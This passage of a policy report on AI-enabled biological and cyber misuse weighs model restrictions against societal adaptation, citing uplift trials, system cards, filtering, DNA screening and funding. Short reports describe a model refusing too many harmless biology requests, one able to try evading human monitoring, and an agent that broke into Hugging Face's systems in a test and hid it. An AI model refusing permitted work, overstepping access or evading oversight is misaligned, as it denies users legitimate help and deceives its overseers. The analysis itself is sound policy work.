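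The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also received a working laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

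A smaller pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), gave ten beginners at Los Alamos National Laboratory a routine exercise with bacteria and also found no significant difference between AI and the internet.

The gains are much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold. On one long-answer virology test, novices using the internet without AI did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant.

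The reason the models helped so little in the laboratory is important for policy. If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, better chatbots might not change much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), published in November 2026 by researchers from RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, draws on the participants' conversations and notebooks. It looks closely at one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, of whom 12 finished the task, which suggested that bench work stopped most of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a correct combination of materials and method. Among those 29, the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice what the original count implied.

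Many of the failures therefore came from wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The 41% figure is probably too high for novices in general, since people who got the first step right may also have been more careful in the lab. Measuring how much current models help would require a new trial.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* suggests how much such a trial might change minds. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat found a fivefold uplift. The first trial took eight weeks to run and another six months to publish, and by then the models it tested were no longer the best.

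### The 2026 system cards

Developers now publish biology test results with each major model, and recent ones show a steady gain for people who already have training. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists using Mythos Preview scored 0.64 out of 1 on a written virology task, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet, though even the best plans had serious gaps.

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons, and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. As a precaution, the company has treated its recent models as past the lower threshold. It judged that Mythos 5, released in June, had not crossed the higher one, but said this was much less clear than before. It also thought that without safeguards the model could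 "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Anthropic's September *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion about the thresholds. Biology experts gave the model a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. It offered overoptimistic plans and made errors that people without the knowledge to challenge them tended to carry forward, which limits novices more than experts.

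In tests of Mythos 5.2, released in November, teams of users produced research proposals in 16 hours, and graders gave none of them more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had not crossed the higher threshold but doubted that this method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The ratings depend on small panels of experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also revised the definition of the higher threshold in August, which makes older and newer judgements harder to compare.

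The safeguards also block legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85% because it had been refusing too many harmless ones (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept the blocks on subjects such as virology and toxicology. Researchers who need help with those subjects can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards, through a vetting programme that Anthropic describes in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

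### Open models and filtered training data

Pan and Cheng (2025) point out in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that none of these safeguards applies to a downloaded model. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI tested the worst case by training a version to be as capable as possible at biology, as an attacker might. This version was still weaker than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk, and at most slightly better than other open models. The release therefore added little marginal risk.

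Open models have improved a lot since then. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, is about level with Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1. Neither Raschka's estimate of the open-model lag nor AISI's covers biology. But if Kimi is about as capable in biology as it is in general, anyone can already download a model about as helpful as the one Anthropic guards with classifiers. A published biology test of Kimi would help settle this.

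Removing text related to biological threats from the training data may still restrict a model after open release, because it acts before the model learns anything. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study by researchers at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, tried this approach. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier decided which ones to drop. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and tested them on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

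The filtered models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered ones and did as well on everything else tested. An attacker can often undo ordinary safety training with a few dozen steps of further training, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best alternatives.

Filtering has important limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. It lacks the knowledge but can still reason about it.
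- The tested models were far smaller than today's leading ones, which might work out some of what the filter removed.
- It protects nobody from models trained without it, including those already published, and an attacker will choose one of those.
- It takes away knowledge that vaccine researchers need, so they would have to use a closed model with vetted access.

Filtering dangerous material out of training data works best if the leading open-weight developers all do it. OpenAI filtered some chemical, biological and nuclear material out of the training data for gpt-oss. An international agreement to filter training data would restrict Chinese and American developers much less than a ban on open weights.

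### Biological design models

Biological design models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can propose new sequences. They are mostly useful to trained scientists, who use them to design medicines and enzymes. Many come from universities and need far less computing than a chatbot, so they are harder to restrict by monitoring large data centres. President Biden's 2023 executive order allowed for this by requiring reports on models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the threshold for general models. The requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025. That month Epoch AI found that only 3% of 375 biological models had any safeguards.

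The Arc Institute, a research organisation, filtered the training data for Evo 2, an open model of DNA published in February 2025, to leave out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. As a result, Evo 2 did poorly on these viruses. Later that year, other researchers found that further training on data about such viruses restored some of the ability. The *Deep Ignorance* models held up better against further training, but the two tests measured different abilities, so they do not show that filtering works better for text than for DNA.

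Controls on data may do more than controls on biological AI models. Existing sequences are public and nobody can withdraw them, but laboratories could restrict access to new measurements that would make the models much better at dangerous tasks. Somebody also has to make a design before it can do harm, and most people would need to buy DNA to do that.

### Defences and their lead times

Toner's list of defences against biological threats includes screening of DNA orders, disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and broader vaccines and drugs. Cleaner indoor air is another defence. The table gives rough costs and lead times. Its figures for respirators and cleaner air are illustrative and based on assumed prices.

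| Measure | Cost | Lead time | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Low; free software exists, but staff must review flagged orders | About a year | Mostly voluntary |
| Early detection | About $125 million a year for the US wastewater network | Two to three years | Running, mainly for known diseases |
| Protective equipment | $1.5 billion for 50 million reusable respirators at $30 each | One to two years | Stockpiles exist, mostly of disposable masks |
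| Indoor air | $97 billion for US commercial buildings at $1 per square foot | Ten years or more | Voluntary standard since 2023 |
| Broad vaccines and drugs | $500 million for one US flu vaccine programme | Four years or more | In development |

DNA screening is the cheapest and fastest adaptation measure. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Members of an industry group, which says it represents about 80% of commercial capacity, have done this voluntarily since 2009. But in a 2023 test by researchers at MIT, 36 of 38 companies filled orders that good screening should have stopped. Screening software also needs updates. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that AI-designed proteins could get past it. After developers updated the software, it caught an average of 97% of the designs most likely to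 work.

A US rule due to take effect in spring 2025 would have required scientists with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the rule within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In December, the European Commission proposed a law that would make screening compulsory in the EU. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a September 2026 article on five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying research, still described gaps in DNA screening and a lack of legal guardrails. A rule limited to federally funded scientists would also not cover private buyers.

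Early detection can't prevent an attack, but it limits the damage. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak two weeks sooner lets officials respond when there are about 1/25 as many. The US wastewater network began in 2020 and covered about 40% of the population within three years. It mostly tests for known diseases. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample can reveal new ones, but it costs more. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting the network's budget to about $25 million.

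Protective equipment and clean air work against almost any airborne disease, including one that nobody has identified. In March 2020 American officials estimated that the national stockpile held about 1% of the masks the country would need in a severe pandemic. Reusable respirators last for years, so governments can buy them before a pandemic, when they are easier to get than once every country wants them. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would also reduce ordinary flu and colds, which helps justify the expense. Engineers wrote the 2023 standard for controlling infection through indoor air in about six months. Installing the equipment takes much longer, because most owners replace ventilation systems only every 15 to 20 years.

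Vaccines are the slowest defence to develop. Britain approved Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome, a pace that depended on years of earlier work on related viruses. CEPI, an international foundation that funds vaccines, wants to cut the time to 100 days. In May 2025 the US government announced a $500 million programme for a universal flu vaccine, with approval planned for 2029. Three months later it cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the kind that manufacturers can redesign fastest.

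The adaptation buffer for help with known pathogens began in February 2025 at the latest, when OpenAI published its forecast. Twenty-one months later, an open model had about the same general score as one that Anthropic treated as dangerous. In that time, governments could have made DNA screening compulsory and bought respirators, but they could not have refitted most buildings. Restrictions on models are most useful for making up this shortfall in time. Even an extra year would help with the faster measures, though not with buildings or new vaccines.

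### Do material bottlenecks make restrictions unnecessary?

Some scientists think the difficulty of laboratory work already provides enough protection. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a September 2026 article in Japanese, reports that many consider existing measures sufficient. An attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and a chatbot supplies only information. The Active Site trial supports this view, since about 94% of participants failed even though the researchers gave them a laboratory.

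Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that this argument treats very different skills as one barrier. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and how to follow a protocol and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Solving undocumented problems takes years of experience, but they argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, so many people have already passed the barrier that stopped the novices.

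Jia and colleagues work for SecureBio, which campaigns for stronger biosecurity, and experienced scientists may underestimate how hard lab work is for beginners. But the reanalysis of the trial supports one of their claims, that bad advice caused many of the failures. AI is also starting to help with laboratory methods. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard procedure 79 times more efficient. Trained scientists did the bench work, so the result is weak evidence about novices, but it suggests that the skill barrier is falling for people with some training.

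The materials barrier can hold only if DNA suppliers screen their orders, and most are still not required to. People who want to rely on bottlenecks instead of model restrictions therefore have a strong reason to support compulsory screening. Until screening is compulsory, a government that dropped model restrictions would be relying on an incomplete barrier.

Model restrictions would still be useful even with strong screening. If an attack requires information, materials and skill, halving the chance of getting any one of them roughly halves the chance of success, and halving it for two cuts the chance of success to about a quarter. This holds only if the barriers are independent, but a capable model may weaken several at once by giving better instructions and correcting mistakes. This matters most for experienced biologists, but the published laboratory trials have tested only beginners.

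## Who pays for adaptation

Defences against fraud, hacking and disease cost money before anything has gone wrong, and whoever pays for them usually gets only part of the benefit. Private organisations therefore buy too little protection, and governments have found it easier to restrict AI companies than to fund the rest. The largest new contributions in 2026 came from AI companies, mostly as access to their own products.

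### Why adaptation gets too little money

Suppose a water utility can buy a security upgrade for $200,000 a year that cuts its yearly chance of a damaging attack from 5% to 1%. An attack would cost the utility $2 million, and its customers and local businesses another $20 million. The upgrade saves the utility an average of $80,000 a year (4% of $2 million), so a manager considering only the utility's costs would turn it down. If losses to customers and local businesses are included, the average saving is $880,000 a year, more than four times the upgrade's price.

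The cost also tends to fall on organisations with little to spend, while large companies can mostly pay for their own protection. Brian Calkin of the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, told Cybersecurity Dive that state and local governments are "among the most targeted and least resourced organizations in the country".

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions are politically tempting because they burden the companies that create the risk and because the president can impose them alone, for example under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry. But resilience needs Congress to pass laws and allocate money, agencies to cooperate, and someone to warn and advise thousands of local bodies. Kapoor and Narayanan think the United States is bad at this because decades of added procedure and veto points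 have weakened the government's ability to carry out its decisions.

The history of encryption fits their account. Congress never authorised the $80 million that the Clinton administration wanted for police codebreaking, whereas the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models needed no vote. But weak capacity can't be the whole explanation, because the US government committed about $10 billion to COVID-19 vaccines within months in 2020. By then voters could see the disease, and few voters demand spending on a harm that hasn't happened. Bernardi and colleagues similarly note that societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

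The main burden of withholding a model falls on the people who would have used it and also doesn't appear in any budget, while a respirator stockpile appears as spending. Kapoor and Narayanan say that resilience, unlike restriction, imposes no costs on AI companies and is far less burdensome than strict nonproliferation. They may be right about the total burden, but hospitals and schools, which did nothing to create the risk, would bear much of it.

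### The comparison with climate finance

Climate policy has had the same imbalance for longer. Bernardi and colleagues' figure of 27% for adaptation comes from a 2023 OECD report. They describe it as a share of total climate finance, but it covers only the finance that developed countries provide or raise for developing countries.

OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) puts adaptation's share of climate finance at a quarter in both 2023 and 2024, down from a third in 2020 but up from 17% in 2016. Adaptation finance rose from $33.6 billion in 2023 to $34.7 billion in 2024, according to Commersant's *Developed countries exceed $100 billion climate finance target for third consecutive year*. Governments promised in 2021 to double the 2019 level by 2025, which would take another $5.8 billion in a single year, about five times the previous increase. The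 UN Environment Programme estimates the need at 12 to 14 times current flows.

These figures suggest that even setting a target for adaptation doesn't produce the money. They are a poor guide to how AI policy should divide its effort between restriction and adaptation, because cutting emissions prevents some warming permanently, whereas withholding an AI model usually delays its equivalents by months. Adaptation therefore probably deserves a larger share in AI policy than in climate policy.

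### What funders have promised and spent

The table lists the main commitments aimed at the harms that AI may cause or worsen.

| Funder | Promise | Recipients | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion, shared with disease research, no end date (2025) | Work on biosecurity, cyber defence, model safety and young people | Over $130 million in resilience grants close to final in 2026 |
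| OpenAI | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support (September 2026) | Utilities, local governments, small banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers | Target is to use it all by early March 2027 |
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations (April 2026) | Glasswing partners; open-source security groups | Partners have used the model since April |
| UK AI Security Institute | £8.5 million (May 2024) | Researchers studying how to protect society from AI risks | First round of £4 million, up to £200,000 a project |
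| ARPA-H | Over $50 million (May 2024) | Teams automating software repair in hospitals | Under way |

In March 2026 the chair of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, expected it to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in health, jobs, resilience and community programmes (Taylor, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who leads the resilience programme, gives a figure of $130 million for it in *Resilience in the age of AI*. The programme plans to concentrate its cyber money on organisations that can't afford good defences. It also pays for research on how AI models behave and how they affect children, so not all of its money goes to adaptation to dangerous capabilities.

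By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (凤凰网, 2026). That is ahead of the March schedule, but the total covers all the foundation's programmes.

The foundation could afford much more on paper. Its tax filing valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of its assets (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)). American private foundations must generally distribute about 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion here, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation. *$1 billion is not enough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a charity expecting superintelligence soon should plan to spend everything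 quickly, and that $25 billion within two years would be a good start. But the foundation's wealth consists of shares and rights to shares, which it would have to sell first.

Other philanthropy also depends on the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the next wave of funding from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, could reach $40 billion a year but depends on two stock market listings. If AI shares fell sharply, much of the private money for adaptation would shrink too, but the models already in circulation would be just as dangerous.

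The promises in the table come to about $1.3 billion, excluding the undated $25 billion. About 85% of the $1.3 billion is access to the two companies' models, along with training and support from OpenAI. The remaining $195 million or so is money that recipients can spend on staff, equipment or research. Americans reported almost $21 billion in losses to online crime to the FBI for 2025, more than a hundred times that amount. Most of those losses didn't involve AI, and nobody knows how many of them the grants could prevent, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale.

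Ordinary public budgets for security and health are much larger than these grants and also protect against AI misuse, but the US government has been cutting some of them. In 2025 the White House proposed cutting nearly $500 million, more than twice the $195 million, from the budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. About a third of CISA's staff left that year. In September 2025 CISA stopped funding the Center for Internet Security's Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends threat warnings to thousands of public bodies, including utilities, hospitals and schools. A year later OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot in which MS-ISAC will train some of the same bodies to use OpenAI's models.

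OpenAI's $1 billion equals what Congress gave state and local governments for cybersecurity over four years starting in 2022, and OpenAI wants defenders to use it in six months. Split among just the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, it would come to $20,000 each. Many of these systems have no security staff, so the training may matter more than the credits.

Public funding for adaptation has sometimes come before a capability spread. Bernardi and colleagues point out that DARPA and ARPA-H, the US research agencies for defence and health, invested in hardening infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Their contest for automated repair began in August 2023, 32 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Nouri (2025) says in *To defend against malicious AI* that the contest showed AI systems could find and patch flaws automatically,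 and wants similar programmes for biosecurity and disinformation. Nouri adds that small utilities, schools and local governments would need tested tools and public support to use the results.

### Taxes, levies, liability and insurance

General taxation suits defences that protect everyone and that no company could sell, such as disease monitoring. In the water example, the government would have to cover at least $120,000 of the $200,000 upgrade before the utility gained from it. A grant that pays only for completed upgrades gives the utility a reason to act but gives AI developers none, and it lasts only as long as legislators renew it.

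A levy on AI developers would be easier to collect because there are few developers, which also makes restrictions easier to impose. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so a 2.5% levy on such spending would raise about $1 billion a year from that company alone. The United States already funds the clean-up of oil spills with a charge on each barrel of oil. A flat charge wouldn't make developers more careful, because a careless company would pay the same rate as a careful one. Lower rates for companies that help defenders, for instance by giving them early access to new models, would give developers a reason to take more care.

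A levy would also not reach foreign developers of open-weight models. American companies would then pay for damage that criminals did with foreign models such as Kimi, and customers would have another reason to switch to those models. Legislators may also spend the proceeds on something other than adaptation. American states collect billions of dollars a year from tobacco taxes and a 1998 legal settlement with cigarette makers, and typically spend less than 3% of it on preventing smoking.

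Liability gives whoever would have to pay the damages a reason to prevent the harm. Making developers liable for attacks carried out with their models would mainly strengthen restriction. A developer would refuse more requests and vet more customers, but it would have little reason to pay for one utility's upgrade, because it can't tell which of thousands of utilities an attacker will choose. Victims would also have to prove which model the attacker used, and with a downloaded model there may be no record.

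Making the utility liable to its customers is better targeted, because it would then save the full $880,000 a year by upgrading and so would upgrade. But a small utility couldn't pay $20 million in damages, and a publicly owned one would recover the money from the customers it had just compensated. Liability works better against companies that sell faulty software to many utilities. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products sold after December 9, 2026, let individuals claim for damage from defective software. They exempt open-source software supplied non-commercially, so volunteer maintainers won't have to pay.

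Insurance passes on the incentives that liability law already creates. If the utility is liable only for its own $2 million loss, an insurer can cut its premium by at most $80,000 for upgrading, which is too little to make the utility upgrade. If the utility is liable for the whole loss, the discount can reach $880,000. Insurers have a reason to check that customers take precautions, and after heavy ransomware losses many began to require a second login check. They are less willing to cover an attack that hits thousands of customers at once. Since 2023 the Lloyd's of London market has required its cyber policies to exclude major state-backed attacks. Covering those attacks would probably need a government guarantee, as terrorism insurance does in the United States.

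Rules can also put losses on an intermediary, as Britain does when it makes banks refund defrauded customers. This gives banks a reason to prevent fraud, and they see enough of it to build detection that no single customer would pay for, though customers have slightly less reason to be careful. The approach works where the loss is financial and the intermediary can cover it. A company that sold DNA to a bioterrorist could never compensate the victims of a pandemic, so making it screen orders in advance does more than making it pay afterwards.

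### Does company money buy lighter regulation?

Voluntary money from AI companies can look like an attempt to buy goodwill from regulators, and the timing of OpenAI's $1 billion commitment gives some grounds for that suspicion. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced the money on the day it unveiled Astra, a model the company said could at times try to evade human monitoring. In July one of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

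Voluntary giving by AI companies could soften regulation even without an explicit deal. Utilities that depend on a free tool may oppose rules that would limit it, and legislators may decide that a levy is unnecessary while the companies are giving. A week before its pledge, OpenAI published *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter supported by more than 150 organisations. The letter asked governments to pay for the defence of essential services and AI companies to provide "significant funding", but proposed no rule requiring the companies to do so.

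Funding can also influence which policies experts study. In August, OpenAI gave grants to 14 independent projects to test, challenge and build on policy ideas it had published in April (OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026)). The recipients are free to disagree with those ideas, but OpenAI chose them as the starting point. The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest, because a rule that lowered OpenAI's value would also reduce the foundation's assets. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that some philanthropic leaders doubt the foundation's independence for reasons like this.

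None of this shows that any government has relaxed a rule in return. The money is also useful. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient, and a water utility that refused the help on principle would be easier to attack.

Compulsory payments would remove the companies' choice of recipients but not the conflict of interest, as the tobacco settlement also shows. In 2003 an Illinois court ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a judgment. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next settlement payment. Attorneys general from more than 30 states, which had sued the company and now depended on its payments, asked the court to reduce the bond.

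A fund that depended on AI revenue could develop the same interest in protecting AI companies. Fixing the contributions by law for several years would weaken that interest, and so would giving control of the grants to a body with no say over regulation. Recipients should get cash instead of credits wherever possible. A utility could then hire an engineer or buy from a competitor, and it wouldn't lose its defences when one company's subsidy ran out.

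## The arguments for restriction and for adaptation

Advocates of restriction and adaptation mostly agree about the danger. Toner, who opposes long-term nonproliferation, accepts that advanced AI could make catastrophic attacks much easier, that enough people would attempt them, that society can't reliably stop them, and that one successful attack might kill thousands or millions. The two sides disagree about how far governments should go to keep the capability out of people's hands.

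### Treating chips like uranium

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue for keeping dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their main premise is that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A pathogen spreads while scientists are still looking for a cure. Power and water operators may leave software flaws open for years because the equipment can't stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is much easier to defend. They want three barriers:

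- Chip security. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that records the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips were still there. Chips could also work out roughly where they are from signal delays, and shut down in an unauthorised country.
- Weight security. Developers would guard their models' weights against terrorists and ideological insiders. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible to keep out the most capable states. They also want an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that equals an expert virologist.
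- Safeguards. Developers would filter requests and verify customers' identities, and governments would test the safeguards. A developer would be presumptively partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

They don't expect any one barrier to hold perfectly. If each stopped 90% of attempts independently of the others, one attempt in a thousand would get past all three. But the barriers are not independent, because once a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, an attacker no longer has to steal weights or evade safeguards, and may need only a few chips. Hendrycks and colleagues also cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing used to train a model and its benchmark performance, which supports chip controls as a limit on who can build the strongest models. But their comparison with uranium is weak in one respect, because the computing needed for any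 given skill keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb does not.

### Weighing misuse against ordinary use

Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask when a limit on a capability is worth the harm it does to legitimate users, a conflict they call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

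Targetedness ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

Multiplying the value ratio by the targetedness ratio gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a restriction is worth having if the product exceeds 1. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a misuse and does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. The value ratio is then 0.1. A filter that blocks 90% of the misuses and 1% of the ordinary requests has a targetedness ratio of 90, so the product is 9. A filter that blocks 50% of the misuses and 10% of the ordinary requests has a product of only 0.5, so it does more harm than good.

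In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anderljung and Hazell expect limits on capabilities to be fairly crude, because a developer rarely knows what a user will do with an answer. Police and social media platforms act later and know more. Anderljung and Hazell therefore advise policymakers to prefer later measures where possible. They think limits on capabilities are most justified when the harm is severe, later measures work poorly and the limit can be well targeted.

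In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in a drug-discovery model so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In a few hours on a 2015 MacBook it listed over 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through a service that filters out very toxic compounds, and letting researchers who need those compounds apply for approval.

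The same example shows the weakest step in their argument. The two researchers used public data and software, so a filter on one company's service stops only people who can't or won't build their own model. If nine in ten of the blocked misusers switched to another model and did the harm anyway, the better filter's score would fall from 9 to 0.9, unless ordinary users could switch as easily.

### Extraordinary regulation

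The journalist Derek Thompson makes a broader case in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He praises the view that AI resembles earlier technologies such as electricity and the car, then asks what follows if that view is wrong. He considers the possibility that AI systems will start to build better ones, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gives a 60% chance of happening by 2028. He points out that cars changed the world but never redesigned themselves as weapons. He writes that an "abnormal" technology would compel governments to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that responds to Thompson, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan read him as endorsing such rules and note that he stresses dangers that even developers can't foresee.

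Fear of self-improving AI doesn't easily justify a ban on sales, because a company can use a model to build its successor without selling it. A government worried about self-improvement would have to regulate training and internal use. A sales ban does address misuse by customers, but that danger exists even if AI is a normal technology. Kapoor and Narayanan also complain that Thompson leaves the restrictions vague, which makes it hard to weigh their downsides.

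### Ever more intrusive control

Toner objects to restrictions that have no end date. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later. A permanent limit on a fixed capability would therefore have to cover computers in private homes, becoming both more intrusive and less effective. Toner notes that some people in the AI safety movement have proposed totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology.

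Toner's argument against permanent restriction is strong, but it doesn't show that adaptation will be ready in time, as Toner admits. Hendrycks and colleagues, its main target, write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to build resilience, whereas Toner takes them to want to prevent proliferation indefinitely. Their proposed ban on publishing expert-level virology models comes closer to Toner's description, since they set no end date for it.

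### Brittle chokepoints

Narayanan and Kapoor make a longer case for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a model can't be the main defence against misuse because it lacks the context that makes a request harmful. For example, a fraudster's software can split a phishing campaign into small tasks that each look innocent. They conclude that the main defences should be where the attack arrives, such as in email filters and browsers.

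They also think that if leaked weights or a cheaper training method undid a restriction, every organisation that had relied on it would be exposed at once. In their reply to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan add that the damage would be greater if society had neglected other defences in the meantime. Restriction would also push more customers onto the same few models, so a flaw in one would affect many products, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

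Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated bug-finding software. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them heavily because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could at one point bring down leading websites.

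Spreading defences across society protects only the organisations that build them, so an attacker can target a water utility that built none. Kapoor and Narayanan also support some chokepoints. They recommend better screening of DNA orders, which works because a limited number of companies make DNA. They are best read as objecting to reliance on a single chokepoint, especially one as easy to get around as access to models.

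Their position had developed by November 2026, when Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, STABL, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinion by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take seriously the obstacles between a new capability and its effects. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, and so try to slow AI down. Other people defend existing institutions and want technology to fit them. The three take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want resilience, which they call the most neglected defence, to become central.

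Slow organisational adoption is a problem for this position. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that attackers don't have to go through it. Defenders usually do, and if hospitals and utilities are slow to adopt useful AI, they will probably be slow to adopt protective AI as well. This is a reason to want some delay in the capability's spread.

### Whether anyone uses the delay

A restriction that gains time is worth little if defenders don't use it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a policy that gives selected defenders a model early and releases it to everyone later. Defenders take a random time to put protection in place, with an average of 1/*μ* years. Adversaries take a random time to obtain a substitute, with an average of 1/*λ* years. If the public release comes after *τ* years, the chance that a defender is protected before either event is

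P = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

The table shows this chance for a head start of one year.

| Average time for defenders to deploy protection | Adversaries find a substitute in 3 months on average | Adversaries find a substitute in 12 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 11% | 26% |
| About 5 months | 38% | 69% |

Extending the head start hardly helps when adversaries are fast. Even without a public release, the 11% chance would rise to at most one in nine, or about 11.1%. Slowing adversaries and speeding up defenders both help, and doing both helps most. The model leaves out leaks by early recipients and fixes that fail, so the real chances would be lower.

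The cases in the earlier sections suggest that some defenders use a delay well. Under Project Glasswing, browser makers and other companies fixed their own code quickly, but most of the flaws reported to volunteer maintainers have no known patch. Governments have done worse, and compulsory DNA screening in the United States is well past its deadline. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that policymakers will be more willing to pay for defences once AI becomes more prominent and the economy grows faster, but there is no guarantee that this will happen during the delay. Commey proposes tying a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of open-source projects covered, which would at least show whether anyone was using the time.

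### Whether an irreversible release calls for caution

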